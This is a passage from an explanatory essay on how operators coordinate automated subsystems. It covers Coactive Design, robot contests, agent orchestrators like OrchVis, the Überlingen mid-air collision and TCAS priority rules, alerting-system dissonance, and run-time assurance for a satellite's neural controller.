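*Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) offers a method for deciding this. It starts from interdependence, the relationships that parties rely on to manage how their work needs or affects each other's. Some of these relationships are required, such as the officer giving the route planner the deadline. Others are optional but helpful, such as a warning that the current ahead is stronger than forecast. Johnson and colleagues suspected that great teams often differ from good ones in how well they handle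 the optional relationships.

The method uses a table and proceeds in five steps:

1. List the tasks and subtasks, and the knowledge, sensing and abilities that each one requires.
2. For each task, name a possible performer and rate its capacity. Green means that it can do the task, yellow that it is not fully reliable, orange that it has some capacity but not enough, and red that it has none.
3. Rate how each of the others could support that performer. Red means that they can't help, orange that their help is required, yellow that it would make the work more reliable, and green that it could make the work more efficient. Then repeat the ratings with a different performer.
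4. Choose which of these relationships to support, and work out what each party must be able to see, predict and change.
5. Build something that meets these requirements, then check what it has done to the other relationships.

The fourth step gives the method its three design requirements. Observability means showing others the relevant parts of one's status and of one's knowledge of the team, the task and the surroundings. Predictability means acting so that others can rely on one's actions when planning their own. Directability means being able to direct others and be directed by them, through anything from a command to a warning. Christoffersen and Woods had named only observability and directability, but their observability included seeing what the machine would do next.

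Johnson and colleagues give an example from Terrence Fong's work on remotely operated robots. A robot can steer around obstacles but can't always tell whether it could drive through one, which a person can judge better. The person therefore has to see the obstacle (observability), the robot has to ask for help before going on whenever it is uncertain (predictability), and the answer has to change what the robot does (directability). Fong met all three requirements with a handheld computer that showed a picture of the obstacle and a yes-or-no question.

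The aim is to provide only as much of each quality as the chosen relationships need, because too much information can be as harmful as too little. Three rows of the analysis for the ship might look like this.

| Task | Performer | Support from others | Must be observable | Must be predictable | Must be directable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Find a speed that meets the deadline | Route planner: has some capacity but lacks the deadline | Officer gives the deadline (required); engine manager gives fuel use at each speed (optional) | Planner shows the officer the deadline it is using; engine manager shows the planner its fuel curve | Planner recalculates whenever the deadline or forecast changes | Officer can change the deadline and choose the speed |
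| Hold the chosen speed | Engine manager: not fully reliable in currents | Route planner measures progress over the seabed (optional) | Engine manager shows the planner the speed it is set to hold; planner shows the engine manager the speed now needed | Engine manager gives notice before departing from the set speed | Officer can approve a new speed once, for both subsystems |
| Protect an overheating engine | Engine manager: can do it alone | Route planner identifies places where losing power is dangerous (optional) | Engine manager shows the temperature trend and the time left; planner shows the next narrow channel | Engine manager slows only at a limit the officer already knows | Officer can delay the slowdown |

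The second row deals with the officer who enters a speed in the route planner and forgets to enter it in the engine manager. The planner can detect the mismatch as soon as the engine manager shows its set speed, many hours before the ship is late. The table of automation levels left out this connection.

In this table, the subsystems exchange only a fuel curve, a set speed, a needed speed and the position of the next channel. Neither needs information about what the other is optimising. This should make the approach practical for subsystems from different manufacturers, who would have to agree on a few shared figures but would not have to reveal how their products make decisions. The customer may have to insist on that agreement.

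Each new relationship also creates new dependencies. Johnson and colleagues give the example of a blind person who gets a guide dog to help with navigation and then needs a way to control where the dog goes. On the ship, if the engine manager uses the planner's figure for the required speed, any error in the planner's position will also affect the engine manager. The officer then needs to see where that figure came from, which adds another item to the display.

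### A test in a robot contest

Johnson and colleagues used the method in the Virtual Robotics Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA. Teams remotely controlled a simulated humanoid robot, which had to walk over rough ground, connect a hose to a tap and drive a car. Each task had five versions, and teams had 30 minutes for each attempt. The connection had a delay of at least half a second. DARPA limited the data that teams could send, to encourage robots that worked on their own. Johnson's team chose to use more data and keep the operator involved. Its robot fell 12 times, but the team won with 52 of a possible 60 points, ahead of 39 for the second team.

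The team's attempt to automate part of the hose task shows why the fifth step matters. The team recorded a successful sequence of movements for grasping and lifting the hose, then had the robot replay it. The sequence often failed because the robot couldn't check its own grasp and the automatic replay gave the operator no chance to check it. The team next let the operator step through the sequence and preview each action, but any failure still meant stopping and recording a new sequence. In the final version, the operator could also change, repeat or skip a step. During the five hose runs in the contest, the operator used 50 of these sequences. Half of them ran without intervention and eight failed, but the team recovered from every failure.

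Keeping several ways to do the same thing was also valuable. The operator gave 99% of arm commands by moving an on-screen virtual arm, which turned red when the real arm could not reach the position. The other 1% controlled individual joints directly. According to the team, three of the five hose runs would have failed without that option.

The contest is good evidence that a robot designed for joint work can perform well, but weaker evidence for the design method itself. The teams differed in their engineers, walking software and interfaces as well as their design philosophy, and no team competed both with and without the method. Johnson and colleagues acknowledged that a creative designer could have invented the same features without the method.

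The contest also involved one operator and one robot. In each hose run, the operator changed the viewpoint of a three-dimensional display 34 times on average, mostly to judge where the hand and the hose were. An operator with six robots couldn't give each that much attention. The robots would have to do some of the checking, and they might then need to observe and redirect one another.

Research on teams of people and autonomous agents extends well beyond this contest. *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, a review of the empirical literature, found 76 articles that met its definition. But that definition, like Chen and colleagues' definition of teaming, requires a common goal, and the ship's subsystems don't have one until the officer supplies it.

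### Whether smarter machines need less teamwork

Johnson and Vera (2019), in *No AI Is an Island*, argue that a machine's ability to coordinate has to grow along with its other abilities, because a more capable machine takes on more complex work, which connects with other people's work in more ways. They point out that pilots typically need longer training for more advanced airliners. They also cite the "autonomy paradox", the US Department of Defense's experience that investment in autonomy raised operating costs instead of reducing them.

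Johnson and Vera also think that comparisons between people and machines often leave out the work people do to keep automation running. Accident statistics include pilots' failures but not the accidents they prevented. In a 2013 study they cite, commercial pilots reported dealing with a safety-critical situation on one flight in five. Johnson and Vera write that if even one in ten thousand of those situations had led to an accident, there would be accidents every day. The one-in-five figure depends on pilots' own reports and on what they regard as critical, so it is better evidence that pilots often intervene than of how many lives they save.

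The argument is most convincing for machines whose work remains connected to other work. An engine manager that holds its speed exactly needs less watching, but one that is also better at finding ways to save fuel may depart further from what the voyage requires. Better engineering removes some of these connections, for example when a route planner receives the deadline directly from the port.

### Tools or teammates

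Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, argues that designers should build machines as tools rather than teammates, because the word "teammate" blurs responsibility. An automated engine manager cannot accept a duty, explain a failure or face the consequences as a human colleague can, at least in the sense that matters to a court. If it cuts power in a channel and the ship runs aground, the officer, the shipping company or the manufacturer must answer for it.

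The objection has more force when there are several machines. Suppose the route planner calculates a speed, the engine manager adjusts it to suit the engine, and the planner accepts the adjustment. If the officer thinks of them as two colleagues who have settled the matter, he or she may not check the speed, and nobody may have decided that it suits the voyage. The officer might have checked if the systems had seemed like two tools whose outputs disagreed without explanation.

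Supporters of teamwork have invited this criticism. In *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) wanted robots to function "less like tools and more like teammates". They can reply that "teamwork" here names a set of design requirements and does not give the machine equal status. Their later method treats the needs of people and machines symmetrically but explicitly allows their capabilities to differ. Klein and colleagues' comparison with a child or a novice does not suggest an equal partner either. An engineer can also test the requirements without settling what the machine is, for example by checking whether the officer can see the speed the engine manager is set to hold.

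The idea of a tool also leaves out how automated systems interact. A route planner and an engine manager, unlike a saw and chisel on a carpenter's bench, keep affecting each other while the officer is busy elsewhere. Somebody has to specify what passes between the two systems, and the teamwork researchers have at least provided a method for doing so.

Much of the disagreement is about vocabulary, because a display of the engine manager's set speed would satisfy both sides. But the two sides still disagree about who may direct whom. In Johnson and colleagues' model, directability runs in both directions, so a machine may influence what a person does. This seems harmless when a route planner warns that the chosen speed will miss the tide. It is riskier if the planner can negotiate a new speed with the engine manager and treat the officer as one more party to the agreement. The rule suggested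 earlier for levels of automation would also suit the ship's speed. Either subsystem could challenge the officer's choice and show its reasons, but only the officer could change it, except in listed emergencies. The ship's log should also record who or what set each value, so that an investigator can trace the decision to a person.

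## The case for an automated coordinator under the human

Even with better displays and more cooperative subsystems, the operator still has to coordinate the subsystems. A third group of engineers would give that work to a software coordinator. The operator states the goals and limits once. The coordinator then divides the work, tracks which tasks depend on which, passes information between the subsystems and consults the operator only about conflicts that need a human decision.

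The case for an automated coordinator gets stronger as the number of subsystems grows. With six subsystems, the operator still instructs only the coordinator, which checks all 15 pairs for conflicts. *OrchVis* (Zhou, 2025) cites a survey of robot swarms which found that the effort of directing separate groups of robots grows at least in proportion to the number of groups. Coordination also suits a computer, which can compare many figures at once and send the same speed value to every subsystem that needs it.

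Barnes, Chen and Hill (2017), in *Humans and Autonomy*, a US Army Research Laboratory report, made a similar argument about soldiers who control several robots. A soldier could attend to each robot in turn only if they could predict when each would need attention, and combat is too volatile for that. The report therefore favoured a software agent that supervises the robots and suggests changes of plan, with a person in overall charge. Larger teams could have several such agents, each with its own robots, and could reorganise if a robot failed.

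The coordinator needs enough authority to be useful but not so much that it replaces the operator. *Multi-Level Human-Autonomy Teams for Distributed Mission Management* (Voshell, Tittle and Roth, 2016) proposed a chain of delegation for crewed and uncrewed military aircraft, in which team leaders pass on authority only within the limits of their own. The paper also warned of a "double-bind" in which a person is responsible for any failure but the automation has the authority to act. The design was conceptual, but engineers have built and tested other coordinators.

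### Playbook

In 2002, an uncrewed aircraft over Afghanistan reportedly needed four or five people to control it, and DARPA wanted one person to control five or more aircraft. *A Playbook Interface for Mixed Initiative Control of Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Teams* (Miller, Funk and colleagues, 2002) describes Playbook, an interface that borrows a method from sport. A team captain calls a play, a named plan that everyone has learned, and the players adapt it to what is happening on the field, so the captain doesn't have to direct every player's movements.

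Playbook gives the operator and the planning software the same set of plays, arranged as a tree of tasks. A ground attack, for example, must include flying in, attacking the target and flying out. It may also include suppressing air defences, which the aircraft can do in any of three ways. The operator can choose only the top-level task or work down the tree to specify how the aircraft should do each part.

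In the prototype, an operator who wanted to stop an enemy from using an airfield first chose the play "Airfield Denial". The operator then had to supply a target, a home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point, and could add constraints such as which aircraft to use or how high they should fly. At any point after that, the operator could press "Finish Plan", and the planner would complete the plan within the constraints or report why it couldn't, for instance because the target was beyond the aircraft's fuel range. A plan for several aircraft could take as few as five selections.

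Playbook differs from a fixed level of automation because the operator decides each time how much to specify. A pilot in a hurry can order an uncrewed wingman to "reconnoitre" an area and let it choose its own path and speed. With more time, or less trust, the pilot can specify both. Miller and colleagues acknowledged that quicker commands give less precise control.

They had not yet tested the idea with people. *A Flexible Delegation-Type Interface Enhances System Performance in Human Supervision of Multiple Robots* (Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues, 2005) reported three experiments with a simple version. Participants used plays, waypoints set by hand or both to direct up to eight simulated robots in a game of capture the flag. The paper concluded that the flexible interface improved performance, which supports Playbook as a way of giving orders. But all the robots were trying to capture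 the same flag, so the experiments did not test whether a planner can reconcile subsystems with different objectives.

### The CSIRO robot team

The DARPA Subterranean Challenge tested coordination outside a simulator. Teams sent robots into tunnels, buildings and caves to find objects such as backpacks, phones and mannequins that stood in for survivors. Each team had one operator, who scored a point by identifying an object correctly and locating it to within five metres. Radio signals travel badly underground, so the operator often lost contact with the robots. CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, entered with the drone company Emesent and Georgia Tech. Their team used drones and both tracked and legged ground robots.

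*Heterogeneous Ground and Air Platforms, Homogeneous Sensing* (Hudson, Talbot and colleagues, 2021) describes how the team changed its method of control over four trials. The team staged the last trial itself after the official cave event was cancelled because of the pandemic.

| Trial | How the operator directed the robots | Main difficulties |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Practice mine, April 2019 | Set waypoints by hand | Manual commands, manual start-up and poor communications overloaded the operator |
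| Tunnels, August 2019 | Mostly set waypoints by hand, though robots could explore by themselves | Waypoints needed good radio links, and repairing the links took up much of the operator's time |
| Unfinished power plant, February 2020 | Gave each robot a starting point, after which it explored alone and came back to share data | Robots bunched together and often did not return to the area they had been exploring |
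| Caves, September 2020 | Let the robots divide the tasks by auction, and adjusted priorities | Robots got stuck on difficult ground |

In the tunnels, operators at first preferred waypoints because they had had little time to train with automatic exploration. The main reason to switch was lost contact, since a robot that depends on waypoints is useless once the operator can't reach it. In the power plant, robots were sometimes out of contact for up to ten minutes. Automatic exploration kept them working, but each robot chose for itself where to go, which led to the bunching. The team therefore needed software to coordinate the robots.

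In the auction, the reward for each task shrinks with the time a robot would need to finish it. A robot bids the amount the task would add to the total reward for its task list. Suppose every task is worth 100 points, less one point for each minute until it is finished. Robot A will finish exploring a junction in 10 minutes and could finish a side tunnel 2 minutes later. The tunnel would raise its total from 90 to 178 points, so it bids 88. Robot B is idle but would need 20 minutes to reach and explore the tunnel, so it bids 80 and loses. Every robot applies the same rules to the bids, so any group in radio contact can divide the work without the operator or a central computer.

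The operator can add a task without choosing a robot for it, or mark a region on the map to change the priority of the tasks inside it. The robots do higher-priority tasks first, regardless of reward. The operator can also effectively close a region that looks dangerous, or reserve it for a particular robot. The engineers introduced priorities partly because they found it hard to choose rewards that produced the behaviour they wanted. The regions were powerful, but Hudson and colleagues conceded that they could be difficult to use.

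The robots' reports also needed filtering. In the tunnels, there were so many false alarms that the operator failed to report two objects the robots had found. On the first run in the power plant, the ground robots reported 13.3 possible objects a minute. The team raised the detection thresholds to bring this down to between five and seven, and later programmed the robots to recognise repeated sightings of the same object. But in the caves, the team missed one object because the thresholds were too high.

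The team correctly reported 11 of 80 objects in the tunnels, 15 of 80 in the power plant and 16 of 44 in the caves. This improvement is hard to credit to the coordinator because the courses, robots and radio equipment also changed. According to *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (2022), the CSIRO team tied with CERBERUS for first place at the September 2021 final, with 23 points each. It lost the tiebreak because it scored its last point later.

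Robinson, Williams and colleagues later measured what the operator contributed (*Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy*, 2022). They ran 12 half-hour missions with the CSIRO system on an outdoor course in Brisbane. In six, the operator could direct the robots at any time. In the other six, the operator could only start the robots and confirm the objects they found. The teams found 90 of 96 objects with the operator's direction and 81 without it. The automatic system ran with operators adjusting it for 70% of the mission, and they rarely drove a robot by hand. On one course, the operator guided the robots past a narrow gap that had stopped them when they ran alone.

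Directing the robots took attention away from other work. Operators reported a higher workload and took an average of 1 minute 43 seconds to look at a new detection, compared with 1 minute 8 seconds when they weren't directing the robots. The experiment had only two operators, both experts with experience of about 100 runs, and they always did the directed missions first. All 12 missions used the automatic coordinator, so the experiment measured the effect of adding human direction but not the effect of the coordinator itself.

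The results still make a good case for automatic division of work, because the robots found 84% of the objects with almost no direction. But the robots, like those in the capture-the-flag game, all had the same objective. The auction assigned robots to tunnels, and no robot had an objective that favored a slower search.

### Coordinating AI agents

Zhou's OrchVis is a design for coordinating AI agents based on language models, and it deals with conflicts between goals directly. Its example is a trip to San Francisco, with separate agents for the flight, the hotel and the daily itinerary. The software that coordinates such agents is usually called an orchestrator. It works in four stages:

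1. It turns the user's request into a set of goals, each with conditions that a computer can check. A goal is a result, such as having a confirmed ticket for less than $400, and searching for flights is only one of the tasks that might achieve it. The user can correct the goals before work starts.
2. It assigns each goal to an agent by comparing what the work requires with a record of the agent's tools, accepted inputs and past performance.
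3. It checks the results against the conditions and shows the user the progress on each goal. The details of the tasks stay hidden unless the user asks for them.
4. If goals conflict, it highlights them and offers alternatives with their predicted cost and risk. In Zhou's example, the outbound flight conflicts with a show that evening. Work stops only on the affected goals. If the user rejects the suggestions, the system plans that part again.

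The third stage distinguishes hard conditions, which a plan must meet, from soft ones, which are preferences. It calculates a score S for each goal:

S = (hard conditions met / all hard conditions) + λ × (soft conditions met / all soft conditions)

The number λ sets how much the preferences, or soft conditions, count. If λ is 0.5, a plan that meets all four of its hard conditions but neither of its two soft ones scores 1. A plan that fails because it misses one hard condition, but meets both soft ones, scores 0.75 + 0.5 = 1.25. Relying on the score alone would therefore be dangerous, which is presumably why the system also reports whether the plan achieves the goal.

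Zhou's four-page paper is a proposal without experiments, and it leaves benchmark tests and user studies for future work. It shows how an orchestrator could present a conflict, but not whether the software would detect most conflicts or whether users would choose well between the alternatives.

### The ship under a coordinator

A coordinator of this kind could run the ship's 360-mile voyage. The officer asks it to reach port without wasting fuel, and it consults the route planner, which proposes 18 knots, and the engine manager, which proposes 12. To choose a speed, it needs to know what an hour is worth. Let w be the value of an hour saved, as a percentage of the fuel the ship would use at 18 knots. The total cost of the voyage at a speed of v knots is then

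100 × (v / 18)² + w × 360 / v

where the first term is fuel and the second is time. The cost is lowest when v³ = 583.2w. The result depends heavily on w, and a deadline changes it again.

| What the coordinator has been given | Speed it chooses | Arrival |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No deadline; an hour is worth 3% of the fuel | About 12 knots | About 5 hours late |
| No deadline; an hour is worth 10% of the fuel | 18 knots | 5 hours early |
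| The 25-hour deadline, but no value for time or fuel | Any speed from 14.4 to 18 knots | On time or early |
| The deadline; arriving early is worth nothing | 14.4 knots | On time |
| The deadline; each hour saved is worth 10% of the fuel | 18 knots | 5 hours early |

The coordinator reliably finds 14.4 knots only if the officer supplies both the deadline and the rule for trading time against fuel. Without the deadline, it would choose that speed only if someone happened to value an hour at 5.12% of the fuel. Even a deadline and a preference for saving fuel may not be enough if the coordinator uses a score like Zhou's. If the soft condition is to use less than 70% of the fuel needed at 18 knots, both 14.4 knots (64%) and 15 knots (69%) meet it and get the same score.

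Once it has this information, the coordinator can save the officer a lot of work. Suppose that after ten hours at 14.4 knots, the engine manager needs to hold the ship to 12 knots for two hours to cool the engine. The ship will then have 13 hours to cover the remaining 192 miles, so the coordinator can raise the speed to about 14.8 knots and log the change without asking the officer. But if the engine can't exceed 12 knots for the rest of the voyage, the ship will be three hours late. The coordinator should then show the officer the alternatives, such as accepting the delay or running the engine hot, because its instructions don't cover the choice between a late cargo and a damaged engine.

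### Stating priorities in advance

The approach assumes that the operator can state such priorities before they are needed. Miller's *Delegation Architectures* lists five things a supervisor can give a subordinate: a goal, a plan, things to avoid, things to include, and a policy. A policy is a general statement of what is more or less valuable, for use when the supervisor must give instructions early to cover circumstances that nobody can foresee in detail.

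Miller's example was a military radio network without enough capacity for every message. A commander might write one rule that gives all requests for weather information an importance of 0.2, and another that gives 0.8 to a reconnaissance mission's requests for weather data from a particular satellite. The software uses the first rule that fits, so the specific rule has to come before the general one. If the general rule came first, the reconnaissance mission's requests would get 0.2.

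Policies can also combine several people's priorities. In another of Miller's examples, a commander rates a request at 0.9, a superior overrides this with 0.5, and the most senior commander averages the 0.5 with their own rating of 0.7 to get 0.6. Miller and colleagues used the same approach for an airline's dispatchers, who have to balance the interests of crew scheduling, maintenance, marketing, finance and passengers. This could help when subsystems belong to different departments or companies, although somebody still has to decide whose rating counts for more.

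Miller described this work as a proof of concept, without rigorous tests of whether it improved people's performance. He also noted that delegating to a poorly matched subordinate can create more work than it saves. An officer might easily spend longer writing policies for a coordinator than choosing a speed for one voyage, so policies make most sense for recurring decisions.

People may also be unable to write good policies. Miller found that priorities varied by commander and situation, which fits Sheridan's observation that people often can't state their criteria exactly. Supporters of coordinators can reply that the operator doesn't have to state everything at the start. Playbook lets the operator add constraints during planning, and OrchVis is designed to prompt the operator for a decision when goals conflict. An officer who has never thought about the value of an hour may find the choice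 easy when the screen shows a three-hour delay beside the risk to the engine.

This reply works only for conflicts between goals that are in the coordinator's data. If the officer takes the telephone call about the deadline but doesn't enter the new deadline, a coordinator that favours fuel will set both subsystems to 12 knots. It will find no conflict to report, and the voyage will seem to the officer to be going to plan.

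## The case for settling conflicts when the system is designed

A coordinator, like a human supervisor, settles conflicts while the subsystems are running, but some conflicts leave too little time for that. If two sources give a pilot opposite commands half a minute before a collision, the pilot has to choose one and act within a few seconds. A fourth group of engineers thinks designers should decide beforehand which subsystem prevails, because they can spend months on a conflict and simulate it thousands of times. The pilot would then only have to carry out the decision.

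Supporters of this view can accept that an operator often has information the subsystems lack, as the ship's officer did about the deadline. But a pilot who hears a collision warning at night usually knows less about the danger than the warning system, which updates its estimate every second. Weighing the two commands also uses up the time the pilot needs to follow either.

Rules made in advance also help when two operators must act differently to stay safe. Two pilots on a collision course will miss each other if one climbs and the other descends, but each pilot's best choice depends on what the other does. They don't have time to discuss it, so they need a rule that both already know.

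### The collision over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev TU154M carrying 69 people from Moscow to Barcelona collided with a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft near Überlingen, in southern Germany. Everyone on the Tupolev and both Boeing pilots died. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from Germany's federal accident investigators, the BFU, reconstructed the last minute before the collision from flight recorders, radar and radio recordings.

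Both aircraft carried TCAS, a collision avoidance system that works independently of air traffic control. It uses altitude reports and other signals from the transponders of other aircraft to calculate how soon each one will reach its closest point. At high altitude, it gives a "traffic" warning 48 seconds before that point and a command to climb or descend at 35 seconds. The systems on two aircraft coordinate their commands, so that one crew climbs while the other descends.

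The aircraft were both at about 36,000 feet and crossing almost at right angles. A controller in Zurich was responsible for keeping them apart.

| Seconds before collision | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 50 | TCAS gives both crews a traffic warning; the aircraft are 9.9 nautical miles apart |
| 43 | The controller starts to instruct the Tupolev's crew to descend quickly |
| 36 | TCAS commands the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend; in the same second, the Tupolev's pilot pushes the nose down |
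| 33 | The Tupolev's copilot points out the command to climb; the instructor in command replies that the controller is guiding them down |
| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction, and the Tupolev's crew acknowledges it |
| 22 | TCAS commands the Boeing to descend faster |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports its TCAS descent by radio, but the controller doesn't take in the report |
| 8 | TCAS commands the Tupolev to climb faster |
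| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

Either remedy alone would have worked. Both aircraft had descended about 1,100 feet when they collided, so they would have passed about 1,100 feet apart if one had stayed level and the other had descended as it did. The BFU concluded that the controller's instruction, though late, would have prevented the collision if TCAS had not also reacted.

The instructor commanding the Tupolev had little basis for choosing between the two commands. He would have needed to know whether the Boeing had a working TCAS, whether its crew was following a command to descend and whether the controller knew about that command. The cockpit display could show the Boeing's relative height and whether it was climbing or descending, but not what its crew had heard. The controller added to the confusion by saying the traffic was on the Tupolev's right when it was on the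 left.

The controller could not resolve the conflict either. TCAS had no active data link to send its commands to air traffic control, and another aircraft's call overlapped the Boeing's radio report. The controller saw the Tupolev start to descend, believed he had solved the problem and turned to the other aircraft. He was working alone at two workstations while his colleague rested, and the telephone system was partly out of action. Maintenance had also disabled a visual alert that would have warned him about two and a half minutes before the collision.

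One of the two commands came from a person, so this was not strictly a case of dissonance between two automated systems. But the crew faced the same problem, since they had two commands and could follow only one.

### The rules before and after the accident

The crew did have written guidance, but it was inconsistent. The BFU compared the documents in force at the time:

- One passage of the Tupolev's flight manual described looking out and following controllers' instructions as the most important ways to avoid a collision, with TCAS as an additional aid. Another passage prohibited any manoeuvre contrary to a TCAS command.
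- The manufacturer's guide described TCAS as a backup to air traffic control. It also instructed pilots to follow a TCAS command that was inconsistent with a controller's clearance, except when they invoked their emergency authority.
- Procedures from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for air transport, left pilots free to use their best judgement. A technical attachment from the same agency said that they must avoid manoeuvres opposite to a TCAS command.
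- A leaflet from Europe's joint aviation authorities gave the clearest answer, which was to follow TCAS if it conflicted with a controller.

FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* attributed differences between national regulators and manufacturers to ambiguity in ICAO's rules. The German investigators treated these contradictions as a cause of the accident, along with the Swiss air traffic service's tolerance of a single controller at night. Yet the Tupolev's manual did settle one conflict between onboard systems in advance. If a ground proximity warning and a TCAS command came together, crews were to give the ground warning priority.

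ICAO later changed its procedures to give TCAS priority. Pilots must now follow a TCAS command to climb or descend even if a controller gives the opposite instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. This rule could occasionally be wrong. For example, a controller might know about an aircraft that TCAS can't detect because it has no working transponder. But under the rule both crews follow TCAS, which matters because TCAS plans a joint manoeuvre that isn't reliable unless both comply. The rule also depends on pilots' compliance, which can't be taken for granted.

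### Kuchar's nine arrangements

The possibility of opposite commands was familiar to engineers before the accident. Kuchar (1998), in *White Paper on Multiple Independent Alerting Systems*, gave the example of one system commanding a climb while another commands a descent. James Kuchar, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was writing about systems that watch for the same kind of hazard with different sensors or different logic. He described three ways to run them:

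- In simultaneous operation, both systems stay on. If one misses a danger, the other may detect it. But one may also raise its level of warning while the other lowers it, and the operator then has to decide which trend is right.
- With complete inhibition, only one system operates at a time. Designers might switch off TCAS during landings on closely spaced parallel runways, where it would give needless alarms, and use a specialised system instead. The handover needs care, because one system could sound an alarm just before control passes to another that detects no threat.
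- In partitioned operation, both systems stay on but each watches different objects. The specialised system might watch the aircraft approaching the next runway while TCAS watches all other traffic. Responsibility for an aircraft can then pass back and forth, and the two systems may command incompatible manoeuvres to avoid different aircraft.

Designers also have to choose how to present the remedy. Both systems can give commands in an identical form, so the pilot doesn't need to know which one produced them. One system can describe the danger while the other gives the commands. Or both can give commands independently, in which case designers need to set priorities between them. Combined with the three ways of running the systems, these options make nine arrangements.

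Kuchar's main example, as he described it in 1998, was a pair of terrain warning systems that ran simultaneously. The older one, the ground proximity warning system, commanded the pilot to pull up. The enhanced system used additional independent information, including a terrain database, to warn of high ground ahead, but did not command a response. It normally warned first. Pilots learned to expect this, so an early warning from the enhanced system alone was no reason to doubt the older one.

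An error in the terrain database might still delay the enhanced system's warning until after the older system's command to pull up, and the pilot might then distrust that command even though it is correct. The enhanced display might also show threatening ground when the older system gives no alert. Having one system describe the terrain and the other give commands therefore removes the risk of opposite commands, but the pilot may still have to decide whether there is any danger.

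Systems that give commands independently also cause subtler problems. In one of Kuchar's examples, a parallel-approach system relies on pilots making a climbing turn, while TCAS commands a climb to avoid other traffic. Both manoeuvres take the aircraft up, but TCAS calculates its climb for an aircraft that isn't turning, so the combined manoeuvre may not gain height fast enough.

Kuchar had little operating experience to rely on and said that the handover problems he described were largely hypothetical. His scheme lists the choices without showing which is safest, but it is useful because it makes designers specify what happens when both systems are active, which the documents at Überlingen had left partly to the crew.

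### When different outputs amount to a conflict

Lixia Song, Kuchar's doctoral student, developed a mathematical way to find these cases. Song's *Modeling, analyzing, and mitigating dissonance between alerting systems* and Song and Kuchar's later *Dissonance between multiple alerting systems* (2003) describe a situation by its state, a set of quantities such as distance and speed. All possible states form the state space. Each alerting system's thresholds divide this space into regions, so overlaying the two systems' regions shows where their outputs differ.

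On the night of the Überlingen collision, for example, TCAS gave commands when 35 seconds remained before two aircraft would be closest, while an audible alert in the Zurich control room sounded when aircraft came within 6.5 nautical miles of each other. Leaving altitude aside, both thresholds can be drawn on a chart with distance along the bottom and time remaining up the side. A vertical line at 6.5 nautical miles and a horizontal line at 35 seconds divide the chart into four regions.

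| Distance | Time remaining | TCAS command | Ground alert |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More than 6.5 miles | More than 35 seconds | No | No |
| More than 6.5 miles | 35 seconds or less | Yes | No |
| 6.5 miles or less | More than 35 seconds | No | Yes |
| 6.5 miles or less | 35 seconds or less | Yes | Yes |

Two aircraft heading straight for each other at a constant closing speed move down a straight line on this chart, towards the corner where distance and time are both zero. Their closing speed determines which regions the line crosses. At about 669 knots, they cover 6.5 miles in 35 seconds, so both systems react at the same time. At 900 knots, TCAS reacts first, when the aircraft are 8.75 miles apart, and the ground alert follows nine seconds later. If one aircraft is overtaking another at 200 knots, the ground alert comes first, with 117 seconds remaining, and TCAS gives its command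 82 seconds later.

At Überlingen, the aircraft were closing at roughly 710 knots. The ground alert sounded four seconds after the TCAS commands, but nobody in the control room heard it. The controller had already given his instruction by then, so the alert could only have emphasised the urgency.

In the middle two rows of the table, the outputs differ but do not necessarily conflict. In the overtaking example, the controller has 82 seconds to separate the aircraft before TCAS acts, which is a sensible sequence. The terrain warnings work similarly, with one system giving an early caution and the other an urgent command. Different outputs become a problem when following one makes it unsafe or impossible to follow the other, or when the operator expects them to agree and loses confidence in both.

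Song's thesis therefore looks for the "dangerous dissonance space", the states from which dissonance can lead to disaster. Finding it requires both a map of the thresholds and a model of how the situation develops. An engineer could take each state where the outputs differ, simulate the operator's possible responses, and mark the state if any response ends in a collision. The situation over Überlingen 36 seconds before impact would be one of the marked states. With the Boeing descending, a climb by the Tupolev would have separated the aircraft, but a descent kept them on a collision course.

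Engineers can use the method to restrict a new system before it is installed. Song applied it to TCAS and a proposed airborne conflict management system, and worked out conditions that the new system's manoeuvres would have to meet to avoid conflict with TCAS. If engineers build such conditions into the new system, the pilot doesn't need a priority rule for those cases.

The two main causes of dissonance are different thresholds, which Song and Kuchar call a difference in logic, and sensor error. Suppose two systems both alert at 6.5 miles, but each measures distance with an independent, normally distributed error that has a standard deviation of 0.1 miles. At a true distance of 6.6 miles, each has about a 16% chance of reading 6.5 miles or less. The chance that exactly one of them alerts is 2 × 0.16 × 0.84, or about 27%. At 6.8 miles, that chance falls to about 0.3%.

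Designers can remove differences in logic by matching the thresholds, but sensor error will still cause some disagreement near the boundary. Giving both systems the same sensor would prevent this, but a fault in that sensor could then cause errors in both. Some dissonance may be worth keeping to preserve an independent check, provided it occurs outside the dangerous states.

### Run-time assurance

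Designers can also build priorities into systems that control a machine directly. In run-time assurance, a simple program that engineers can verify stands between a complex controller and the machine. It passes on the controller's commands while they are safe and overrides them when they would break a safety limit. A basic version is a spacecraft's "safe mode", which responds to a fault by turning the solar panels to the sun and trying to contact the ground.

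*The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2025) describes a more precise version from the US Air Force Research Laboratory. A neural network, trained by trial and error in simulation, steers one satellite around another to inspect it. It is very difficult to prove that such a network will always behave safely. The programme's researchers did so for a simple two-dimensional docking task, but the method is limited to small problems. Run-time assurance doesn't require engineers to understand the network, because it checks only the network's commands.

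The check works as follows:

1. Engineers write each safety limit as a function h of the satellite's state, which is zero or positive while the satellite is within the limit. The safe set contains the states in which every such function is at least zero.
2. The network proposes a command.
3. The assurance program works out whether the command would keep the satellite in the safe set.
4. If it would, the command passes unchanged. If not, the program replaces it.

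Filters commonly replace a command in one of two ways. A switching filter hands control to a simpler backup controller that engineers have already verified. An optimising filter finds the permitted command u closest to the proposed command p by minimising (p − u)².

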